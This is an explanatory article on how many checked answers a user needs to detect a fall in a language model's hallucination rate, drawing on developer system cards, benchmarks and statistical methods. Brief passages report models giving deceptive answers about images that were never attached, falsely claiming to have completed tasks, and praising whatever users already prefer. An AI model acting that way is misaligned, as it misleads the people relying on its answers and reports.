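# Can experienced users tell from everyday use whether a model's error rate has fallen?

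## What an error rate is, and how far it is said to have fallen

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write fluently whether or not the content is true, so they sometimes cite a court case that doesn't exist or confidently give a date that is off by a decade. Researchers and developers call these errors hallucinations. Developers measure how often they occur and usually announce with each new model that they have become rarer. People who use the models all day also have opinions about this, but how far those opinions can be trusted depends on how large a change a person can detect during ordinary work.

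Suppose a market analyst has asked ChatGPT about twenty questions a day for two years. A month after a new model arrives, she tells a colleague that it "hardly ever makes things up now". She may well be right, but her verdict depends on more than how often the model makes errors. She has to notice an error, which she could easily fail to do if it is a plausible figure in the fourth paragraph of an answer. Weeks later, she has to remember it, compare it with what she recalls of the old model, and think the result worth reporting. A change in any of these steps can change her verdict even if the model's error rate stays the same.

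### Errors out of how many?

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. Most of the confusion about published figures comes from what counts as an opportunity, which can be a single factual claim, a whole response, or a test question.

Suppose a model writes 100 responses with eight factual claims in each, and 40 of the 800 claims are false. The error rate per claim is 5%. The error rate per response is 15% if the false claims are all in the same 15 responses, but 40% if each is in a different response. A user who judges whole responses would find the model much worse in the second case, even though the error rate per claim is the same.

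OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that the maker of ChatGPT issued with GPT-5 in August of that year, has rates of both kinds. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, let the models browse the web, and had another AI model look for factual errors in the responses. It compared each new model with the one it replaced: gpt-5-main, the fast model, with GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, with o3. The chart that OpenAI published has these numbers:

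| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The rates per claim are lower, as expected, since a response contains several claims. They also include minor errors, while the rates per response count only major ones.

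The last column matters more than it seems to. If GPT-4o made 6.8 correct claims per response and 12.9% of its claims were wrong, then it made about 7.8 claims per response, of which one was false. The same sum for gpt-5-main gives about 6.5 claims and 0.63 false ones. So the number of false claims in an average response fell by 38%, although the error rate per claim fell by only 26%. The difference comes from gpt-5-main saying less. A model can reduce the errors its users meet simply by writing shorter answers, and a user has no easy way to tell that apart from better knowledge. (Note also that GPT-4o made about one false claim per response on average while four responses in five had no major error. Most of the false claims must have been minor, or have come in bunches.)

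OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grading model had extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That is somewhat reassuring, but 25% is a lot of disagreement when the error rate being measured is 4.5%. A grader like this can still rank two models correctly if it makes the same kinds of mistake on both, so the ranking deserves more confidence than the absolute error rates.

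The choice of prompts makes a larger difference than the choice of denominator. The error rate on ChatGPT-like prompts fell by 65% per claim and by 78% per response from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3, a fall of more than 80%, on LongFact and FActScore, two public sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. The share of wrong answers fell by 13%, from 46% to 40%, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without web access. All of these figures compare the same two models and come from the same document, so someone could quote it selectively to argue either that hallucinations had nearly vanished or that little had changed.

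OpenAI also asked the two models questions about images after removing the images. On this test, o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. If the analyst forgot to attach a chart and the model described it anyway, she would surely say it had made the description up. OpenAI classes such responses as deception, along with false claims to have completed a task, and includes neither in the hallucination rates above.

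### The rate that counts only what the model got wrong or left blank

A model that lacks an answer can guess or say that it doesn't know, and this choice can greatly affect its error rate. On SimpleQA, the older small model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, so it hardly ever declined. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined about half. Its error rate was about a third of o4-mini's, although it answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

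The best-known benchmark built around this distinction is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed it to test whether models recall facts correctly across many fields and abstain when their knowledge runs out. It yields a figure called the "hallucination rate", and the name has misled a lot of readers. By the definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, the rate is

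incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Artificial Analysis calculates its rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, while OpenAI's rate for SimpleQA is a share of all questions. In every hundred SimpleQA questions, there were 45 that gpt-5-thinking did not get right, and it gave a wrong answer to 40 of them. Its error rate is therefore 40% by OpenAI's method and 89% by the Artificial Analysis formula.

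So a model with an accuracy of 57% and a "hallucination rate" of 86% gives a wrong answer to about 37% of all questions, because the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions it doesn't answer correctly. That is still a lot, but these are difficult questions that the model has to answer from memory.

The hallucination rate can also stay the same while users get fewer wrong answers. If the next version of this model got 80% of the questions right and guessed just as readily at the rest, its hallucination rate would still be 86%, but the share of questions it answered wrongly would fall from 37% to 17%. Anyone who used it daily on such questions would be justified in saying that it makes things up less.

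When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. The net score is positive when a model gives more correct answers than wrong ones, and declining to answer does not lower it. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54, on a version from which Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that had become too easy. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. The two figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and just under 5% wrongly, and left most of the rest unanswered.

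Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model at that date, with 68% of its answers to the questions correct. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, more than four times Carbon's share. Someone who moved from Fable 5.1 to Carbon would get fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. It is hard to guess whether that person would call Carbon more reliable or just less helpful. A third model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

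### What OpenAI has reported since August 2025

OpenAI's next widely quoted figure came with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking, on ChatGPT queries stripped of identifying details. According to the table at the end of the announcement, 91.2% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's answers and 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's were free of errors when the models could search the web, so the error rate per response fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search, it fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, a drop of about 6%. On these numbers, turning on web search in GPT-5.1 Thinking would have reduced errors more than upgrading to GPT-5.2 Thinking without search.

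AIgazine, a news site, reports a slightly different pair of figures, 8.8% to 5.8%, based on the charts in the system card for GPT-5.2. These are the shares of responses with at least one major error. The launch table counts answers without errors of any kind, and OpenAI ran that test at the highest reasoning setting, so the two pairs need not match exactly. The card, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), describes the improvement more modestly than the company's announcement of the same day. It says GPT-5.2 Thinking's factual accuracy is "on par with (or slightly better)" than that of its predecessors. Both descriptions are defensible, because a fall from 8.8% to 5.8% cuts the error rate by about a third but changes the result for three answers in a hundred.

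AIgazine's reading also includes the original GPT-5 Thinking, at 7.3% of responses, which would mean that GPT-5.1 did worse than its predecessor on this test and GPT-5.2 did better than both. The figures are also hard to compare across documents. In August OpenAI put gpt-5-thinking at 4.8% of responses and 4.5% of claims. By December, if AIgazine read the charts correctly, nominally the same model was at 7.3% of responses and 1.1% of claims. One rate had risen by half and the other had fallen by three quarters. The model alone could hardly account for this, and a change in the prompts, in the grader, or in how the grader divides a response into claims is a more likely explanation. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those at launch. A trend pieced together from several documents is therefore probably not meaningful, though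 a fall within one document can be.

The 2026 announcements were about ChatGPT's default model, the fast one that most people use. Catenaa's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Targets AI Hallucinations* (2026), a news article from March, reported a drop in errors in high-stakes fields of 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without it. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) claimed that the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on especially challenging conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

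| Change of model | Prompts | Unit | Before and after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to gpt-5-main | ChatGPT-like, with browsing | responses with a major error | 20.6% to 11.6% | 44% |
| o3 to gpt-5-thinking | ChatGPT-like, with browsing | responses with a major error | 22.0% to 4.8% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 Thinking | ChatGPT queries, with search | responses with any error | 8.8% to 6.1% | 31% |
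| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 Thinking | ChatGPT queries, no search | responses with any error | 12.7% to 12.0% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 Instant | high-stakes topics | claims | no base rate | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 Instant | conversations flagged by users | claims | no base rate | 37.3% |

The missing base rates make it hard to tell whether users would notice the improvement. A fall of 52.5% could take the share of false claims from 10% to under 5%, or from 1% to under 0.5%. An attentive user might well notice the first change, but would have to check a very large number of claims to notice the second. The announced falls of 26.8% and then 52.5% can be combined into a total fall of 65% only if both tests used the same prompts and the same way of counting, and there is no sign that they did.

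The flagged conversations are all cases in which a model had already made an error and a user had caught it. They are a sensible place to look for improvement but a poor guide to everyday use, where most answers contain no error and, as later evidence shows, some errors are never flagged. Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so even the unchanged old model would get some of these prompts right on a second try. This doesn't matter if OpenAI compared fresh answers from both models. But if it compared GPT-5.5's fresh answers with the answers users had flagged, part of the 37.3% reduction would have come from this variation rather than from any improvement in the model. OpenAI does not say in its announcement which comparison it made.

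### Why none of these is the analyst's own rate

Every figure in the table is an average over a particular set of prompts. The figures closest to ordinary use are averages over ChatGPT's traffic, which mixes homework, recipes, tax questions and many other topics in proportions that no individual user shares.

Suppose that 80% of the analyst's requests are routine and that the old model makes errors in 2% of its responses to them. The other 20% concern obscure private companies, and the model makes errors in 30% of those responses. The overall error rate she encounters is 7.6%, while a colleague who asks only routine questions encounters a rate of 2%. If a new model halves the error rate on routine requests and leaves the rate for obscure companies unchanged, the colleague's rate falls by half, but the analyst's falls by only about a tenth, to 6.8%. They could therefore truthfully report quite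 different things about the same two models.

Error rates also depend on settings. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 at the maximum reasoning effort, which many people never select. GPT-5 in ChatGPT came with a router that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, so a user could get answers from both the model with an 11.6% error rate and the one with a 4.8% rate in the same afternoon without choosing either. Rates also varied by topic. With browsing on, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five domains, including law, tax and current news. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's figures would have supported an analyst who worked only in those fields, with search always on, in saying that the model "hardly ever" made errors, at least if she meant errors in individual claims.

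### Old failures, tested again

Company figures compare one release with the last, while a Stanford University study, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), covers a longer period and does not depend on a developer's choice of prompts. Queen and Zou reran the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect across release dates and used it to estimate the effect on 30 September 2026, on a scale where 1 meant as strong as in the original paper and 0 meant no effect. They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

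By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings, or 44%, had expired. Another 17 had weakened, eight persisted, and three had grown stronger, including models' tendency to praise whatever the user already prefers. Most of the expired findings concerned failures of capability, such as miscounting the letters in a word or dropping a correct answer when the user objects.

Invented references are among the expired findings. In 2023, the researchers Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely fabricated a citation. The label "expired" would also fit a rate of 11%, a fifth of the original, but the scientist and blogger Stephen Turner, who reviewed the results in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), describes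 the leading models' rate as at or approaching zero. Some of the other models still invent references.

A fall from 55% to nearly nothing is far larger than a fall from 8.8% to 6.1%, and nobody needs statistics to notice it. If the analyst meant fake sources when she said that the model hardly ever makes things up, the evidence supports her, provided she uses one of the better models.

The 44% probably overstates how quickly obscure weaknesses fade, because the 50 findings are well-known ones, which developers have the most reason to fix. Queen and Zou put hallucinations in niche domains and invented names of software packages in the group that had weakened without disappearing. Those are harder to spot than a reference that leads nowhere.

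Fake references have outlasted the models that produced most of them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, after a sharp rise that followed the spread of language models. This is consistent with the Stanford result. The 2025 citations came from models of that year or earlier, not all of them the best available, and the number of errors can grow while the error rate falls if many more people use the tools. Each fake reference also got past the person who put it in the paper. Many of these people would presumably have said no if asked at the time whether their model made up sources.

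## How many checked answers it takes to see a fall

The people who put those references in their papers had not checked them. Suppose instead that the analyst checks five of her twenty answers every day, always judges them correctly, remembers every result, and asks the same kinds of question year after year. No real user does all this, so if a change is too small for her to detect, a real user who checks as many answers can't detect it either.

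Only checked answers count here, meaning those she has established to be right or wrong. The other fifteen a day could contain many errors without her knowing. Error rates in this section are per response unless stated otherwise.

### False alarms and missed changes

Suppose the model makes an error in 10% of its responses and the analyst checks 100 a month. She will find ten errors in an average month, but she could easily find seven one month and thirteen the next without any change in the model. Statisticians call this sampling noise. With an unchanged model, her counts for two successive months will differ by at least five more than a quarter of the time. A new model that halved the error rate would also lower her monthly count by five, on average. So if she finds ten errors in October and five in November, she can't tell whether the model improved or she had a lucky month.

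A statistical test is a rule for how large a difference must be before a user treats it as real. A false alarm occurs when the test indicates a change but the true error rate has stayed the same. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of this. A two-sided test looks for changes in either direction, and its false alarms are split evenly between the two. If a thousand users each ran one such test on an unchanged model, about 25 would conclude that it had got better and another 25 that it had got worse.

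The test can also miss a real change. Statistical power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. At the usual target of 80%, the test still misses one in five real changes of that size. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, explains that researchers tolerate more misses than false alarms because they worry more about false alarms. The analyst has reason to do the same, because she may stop checking if she wrongly decides that the errors have gone.

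### The calculation

Gan gives a standard formula for comparing two proportions. The number of checked answers she needs in each period, before and after the change of model, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The square brackets hold the sampling noise of the two periods, since an outcome that occurs with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). The bottom line is the square of the fall. For a fall from 10% to 5%, the steps are:

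- Noise in the old period: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09
- Noise in the new period: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475
- Total noise: 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.1375
- Square of the fall: 0.05² = 0.0025
- Noise divided by the square of the fall: 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025 = 55
- Result: 2.8² × 55 = 7.84 × 55 = 431.2, which rounds up to 432

She therefore needs 432 checked answers from the old model and 432 from the new one. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* includes a worked example of a trial comparing two treatments for broken ankles, after which 10% and 5% of patients need further surgery. A slightly different formula gives 433 patients in each group.

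The table applies the formula to several falls in error rate, including some that OpenAI has published. It uses unrounded values instead of 1.96 and 0.84, which slightly changes the larger counts.

| Fall in the error rate | Example | Checked answers in each period | Errors she would find, old and new | Days in each period, at five a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.0% to 4.8% | o3 to gpt-5-thinking | 58 | 13 and 3 | 12 |
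| 20.6% to 11.6% | GPT-4o to gpt-5-main | 258 | 53 and 30 | 52 |
| 10% to 5% | invented | 432 | 43 and 22 | 86 |
| 8.8% to 5.8% | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, system card | 1,177 | 104 and 68 | 235 |
| 2% to 1% | invented | 2,316 | 46 and 23 | 463 |
| 12.7% to 12.0% | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 34,675 | 4,404 and 4,161 | 6,935 |

If her questions resembled OpenAI's test prompts, she could have seen the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking after less than two weeks with each model. So a careful user who said in autumn 2025 that GPT-5's reasoning model made far fewer errors than o3 could well have noticed a real difference. The same user would have needed about eight months with each model to see the next fall, from 8.8% to 5.8%, and 19 years with each to see the fall in the last row.

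The 58 in the first row is a little too low. The formula uses an approximation that Gan considers appropriate only when each group has at least five expected errors, and here the new model would make about three. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the same kind of approximation usually understates the uncertainty when language models are tested on fewer than a few hundred data points. A standard correction for small counts raises the figure to roughly 70, which is still only two weeks of checking.

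### Why the same halving gets harder to see

A fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% takes more than five times as many checked answers to detect as a fall from 10% to 5%, although both halve the rate.

The column of errors found shows why. To detect a halving, she has to find about 45 errors by the old model and about half as many by the new one, more or less regardless of the rate. Finding 45 takes about 450 checked answers if the old model gets one in ten wrong, and about 2,250 if it gets one in fifty wrong. When errors are rare, nearly all the answers she checks are correct, and these do little to help her tell a low rate from a very low one.

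The formula gives the same result. For a small rate p₁ that falls by half, the noise is roughly p₁ + p₁/2, or 1.5p₁, and the square of the fall is p₁²/4. Dividing one by the other gives 6/p₁, so n is about 47/p₁. Each further halving therefore takes about twice as many checked answers as the one before: 432 for 10% to 5%, 903 for 5% to 2.5%, and 1,845 for 2.5% to 1.25%. (The general rule is harsher. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, note that halving the difference quadruples the sample if the noise stays the same. Here the noise also shrinks as errors become rarer, so the sample only doubles.)

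If models improved steadily, with the error rate halving every year, even this ideal user would find each year's progress harder to see than the last. She could easily conclude that progress had stalled.

### The smallest fall she could detect

Users don't normally choose how many answers to check in order to reach a certain power. They check what their work requires. It is then more useful to turn the calculation round and ask for the minimum detectable fall, the smallest drop in the error rate that a given number of checked answers would reveal with 80% power. Starting from 10%, the formula gives:

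| Checked answers in each period | The new rate must be no higher than about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 200 | 3% |
| 300 | 4% |
| 432 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% |

With 100 checked answers in each period, she can count on noticing a fall only if errors almost disappear. With fewer than about 70, she would miss even a fall from 10% to zero more than one time in five.

She might get lucky and detect a smaller fall, but she would then probably overestimate it. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 5% and she checks 100 answers from each model. The test will detect the fall only a fifth to a quarter of the time. To pass an exact test, her two counts must differ by at least six errors, for example six against none. If she found ten errors by the old model, she can have found at most two by the new one. The true difference averages five errors, so any significant fall she finds will look larger than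 the real one.

Professional evaluators have the same difficulty with much better data. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference between two models, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. In another example with 198 questions, the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 percentage points, or 7.5 points if each model answers every question ten times. These figures assume that both models answer the same questions, an advantage the analyst lacks because she asks the new model about new work. They also assume that the models get about half the questions wrong, where noise is greatest, so they do not apply directly to an error rate of 10%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which applies Miller's example to coding tools, cites 2020 research that found many test sets were too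 small to detect the improvements researchers reported with them.

### Whether the model lasts long enough

At five checked answers a day, she needs 86 days to check 432 answers, and she has to do this for each model. If she works only on weekdays, that is about four months before the change and four months after it.

The default model may be replaced before she has checked enough answers. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant about two months after reports of GPT-5.3 Instant. Even if she checked five answers every day for those two months, she would have only about 300 from GPT-5.3 Instant, enough to detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to about 4% but not to 5%.

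She could finish sooner by checking all twenty of her daily answers, which would take only 22 days with each model, though few people have time for that. If she was willing to ignore any sign that the model had got worse, she could use a one-sided test and check only about 340 answers in each period.

Her long experience could help more if she had learned the old error rate exactly from two years of use. She would then need only about 240 checked answers from the new model, or 48 days. This is probably the best statistical argument for listening to experienced users, but it requires that she used the same old model for both years. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years has used a series of models, and their average error rate is not the error rate of the model that the new one replaced.

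Hospitals have run into the same problem when comparing individual surgeons. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, a review, describes several attempts that used a large American database of operations. Many found that reaching 80% power would take far more operations than the surgeons had performed. One analysis of 2,724 physicians in 51 Illinois hospitals over 30 months found a median reliability of 0.1, which means only about a tenth of the variation in recorded results reflected real differences between physicians. Hospitals had this difficulty even though surgical complications are much more memorable than a wrong date in a chatbot's answer, and staff write them down.

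### What a clean spell shows

Many users don't count errors. They say something like "I haven't caught it in a mistake for weeks", which is evidence, though usually weaker than it feels.

*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) gave doctors what is now the standard method, the rule of three: if none of n patients has had a complication, one can be 95% confident that the risk is no more than 3/n. For a model with error rate p, the chance that n independent answers are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a value very close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 answers with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

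Whether 100 correct answers in a row show an improvement depends on the old error rate. If the old model made errors in 10% of its responses, it would have about a one in 38,000 chance of producing such a run, so seeing one from the new model is excellent evidence of a fall. If the old rate was 2%, the old model would produce such a run 13% of the time, so the user would learn very little from seeing one.

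Even a change for the worse can leave a clean record. Hanley and Lippman-Hand imagined a contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients and none has a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice based on a single series.

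Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that 3/n is a worst case and that people who use it ignore what they already know. For the contrast agent, they start from a belief that the new agent's risk averages 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and has a 95% chance of being below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate drops to 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%, compared with the 1.8% limit from 3/n. The objection is fair, but their result depends heavily on the starting belief, which already puts most of the probability on a risk very close to zero.

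If the analyst has read an announcement that the new model makes half as many errors, she may reasonably believe it after fifty answers without an error. But part of her confidence then comes from the announcement, so a colleague who treats her opinion as independent confirmation is counting the same evidence twice.

Clean spells, in which a user notices no errors, are also more common than people expect. Suppose a user notices one error a week on average, at random times. The expected number in a given three weeks is three, so by the rule of three, the chance of noticing none is about 5%. But a year contains many three-week periods. Even if the model doesn't change, this user will have two or three clean spells at least that long in an average year, and the chance of at least one is over 90%. If one happens to begin the week after a new release, the user will probably credit the release.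 Even if the new model had halved the error rate, the chance of a given three weeks being clean would be only 22%.

### Errors that come in bunches

The formula treats every checked answer as independent evidence, but answers from the same conversation can be wrong for the same reason. If the analyst asks five questions about one obscure company and the model has little information about it, several of the answers are likely to be wrong together. She therefore learns less about the overall error rate from five errors in one conversation than from five errors in five conversations.

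The size of the effect depends on how strongly the answers in a conversation are correlated. At a correlation of 0, an error in one answer doesn't change the chance of an error in the others, and at 1 the answers are all right or all wrong. With m answers per conversation and a correlation of ρ, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For five answers and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. Her 432 checked answers are then equivalent to only 240 independent ones, and she needs about 778 in each period, which takes 156 days instead of 86. A hundred answers without an error are equivalent to about 56 and are still consistent with an error rate of roughly 5%.

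The 0.2 is an assumption, but Miller measured the same effect on standard tests with Anthropic's models. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The uncertainty in its score was three times as large as it would be if the questions were independent, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On a set of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the uncertainty was 1.9 times as large. On RACE-H, which also asks several questions about each passage, it was only 1.1 times as large. Without records, the analyst cannot know which of these tests her own work resembles.

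### Looking every day

So far she has compared the two periods only once, after both had ended. Hardly anyone does that with a new model. Users form an opinion on the first day, revise it as they go, and tend to announce it once they feel sure.

Checking repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm, because each look is another chance for sampling noise to pass for a real change. In 1974, the statistician Klim McPherson showed doctors that testing accumulating results ten times raises that risk from 5% to nearly 20%, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. To bring it back to 5%, researchers who look ten times need a threshold of about 1% at each look.

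Website owners make the same mistake when they show visitors two versions of a page and keep checking which one is ahead. Miller (2010) calculated in *How Not To Run an A/B Test* that owners who test after every visitor, and stop at the first significant result or at 150 visitors, whichever comes first, will find a "significant" difference between two equally good versions 26.1% of the time.

The analyst looks every day for months and has no formal threshold. If she mentions the model to colleagues only when a run of good answers has impressed her, they will hear about her lucky runs and not the ordinary weeks. She could avoid this by choosing a number of checked answers in advance and waiting until she reaches it to judge. She could also look more often with a stricter threshold, but she would then need more answers to have the same chance of detecting a real fall.

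### A failure that stops

All this applies to errors that are fairly rare and scattered over many requests. But a model may get the same request wrong every time until a new version consistently gets it right.

Suppose a prompt failed five times out of five with the old model and passes five times out of five with the new one, each time in a new conversation. If the models were equally good at it, there would be 252 equally likely ways to place the five failures among the ten attempts. Only one of these puts all the failures with the old model. A two-sided test also counts the one that puts them all with the new model, so the probability of such an extreme result by chance is 2/252, or about 0.008. Ten attempts are enough here because the change is so large. Four failures followed by four passes would also be enough, at 2/70 or about 0.03, but three and three would not, at 2/20 or 0.10.

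She must have chosen the prompt before trying the new model, because if she searches through dozens of unreliable prompts for one that used to fail and now works, she may well find one by luck. But many experienced users have a favourite request that always used to go wrong, and when they report that it now works, they are probably right about that request. A fall in invented references was nearly as easy to detect. For a fall from 55% to almost none, checking about a dozen references from each model, all from separate requests, would have been enough.

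## Which errors a user notices

A user can check a dozen references quickly, because a search for an invented paper won't find it. Few other errors are as easy to detect. The analyst reads fifteen answers a day without checking them, and an error in one of them changes her opinion of the model only if it looks wrong to her.

The noticing rate is the share of a model's errors that the user recognises as errors. She will also sometimes reject an answer that was right. The error rate she experiences is therefore

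noticed rate = true rate × noticing rate + (1 − true rate) × share of correct answers she wrongly rejects.

Suppose for the moment that she never rejects a correct answer, and that she checks nothing and relies on reading. These are three things that could happen when a new model arrives:

| What changes | True error rate | Noticing rate | Responses in which she notices an error |
|---|---|---|---|
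| Only the model | 10% to 5% | 30% throughout | 3% to 1.5% |
| Only the user | 10% throughout | 60% to 30% | 6% to 3% |
| Both | 10% to 5% | 30% to 60% | 3% throughout |

If only the model changes, the number of errors the user notices halves, as does the true error rate. To be sure of the change, she needs 1,531 answers in each period according to the formula, compared with 432 if she checked every answer. But she can read answers faster than she can check them. Reading 1,531 at twenty a day would take her 77 days, while checking 432 at five a day would take 87. So a user can miss most of the errors and still measure the change correctly, as long as she misses the same share before and after.

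If the share of errors a user notices changes between two periods, checking more answers won't correct her comparison. If that share drops from 60% to 30%, about 750 answers in each period will give her an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant improvement in a model that hasn't improved. If it doubles while the model's true error rate halves, the two changes cancel out, and she won't detect the improvement however many answers she checks.

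Users also reject some correct answers, which makes a fall in the error rate harder to detect. Suppose a user notices 30% of errors and rejects 2% of correct answers. If the true error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the share of answers she rejects falls from 4.8% to 3.4%. The error rate has halved, but her rejections have fallen by less than a third, and she needs over 3,100 answers in each period to detect the change. If a user becomes stricter over time, she will reject more answers of the same quality, which can hide an improvement entirely.

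### What people miss when they read

Nobody has measured the analyst's noticing rate, but there are experiments on how well people tell true answers from false ones. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions. One was correct, one contained a subtle fabrication (a minor hallucination) and one a blatant fabrication (a major hallucination). Asked what colour the sun is when seen from space, the model wrote that it is white, that it is pale violet, or that space agencies guard the secret of its neon green. Each of 419 American adults saw 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. About half of them saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The average ratings were:

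| Answer | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 |

People ranked the three kinds in the right order, but even with the warning, they rated the minor hallucinations above the midpoint of 3 on average, meaning more accurate than not. Without a warning, they rated the blatant ones only about half a point below the midpoint. We can't calculate from these averages what share of people noticed the errors, because a 3.29 could mean that everyone was unsure or that some people were fooled and others weren't. But the ratings did depend heavily on the size of the fabrication.

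The one-sentence warning slightly lowered the ratings of false answers and barely changed those of correct answers. If a company adds such a warning to its chat window between two periods that users are comparing, they may notice more errors in the second period even though the model has not changed.

In a second experiment, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (*Catch Me if You Search*, 2025) showed 560 people nine answers each from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw only the answers, another also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question, and a third ran the searches themselves. Both groups with search results rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the first group did and thought less of the model. All three groups saw the same answers, so the lower opinion came from better checking rather than a worse model. Only the people who ran their own searches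 also rated correct answers higher and felt more confident in their judgments.

In one respect, both experiments probably overstate how well everyday readers notice errors. The researchers asked participants to judge the accuracy of every answer, and two thirds of the answers were false. The analyst isn't asked to judge each answer, and she meets far fewer errors. On the other hand, she knows her field, while the participants were members of the public reading about the sun and swallowed chewing gum.

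### What experts catch in their own field

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries on questions about skin disease. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone. After each one, the doctor saw an answer with citations from CORA, a system the researchers had built on Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout. The doctor then judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and answered the question again. CORA's answers raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

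According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, or 12.5%. The doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of those 92, about a third. In some of the other 61, they may have distrusted CORA without finding the right answer, so they may have noticed more than a third of its errors. But these doctors were specialists working in their own field who had just thought about the question, so other users may notice fewer.

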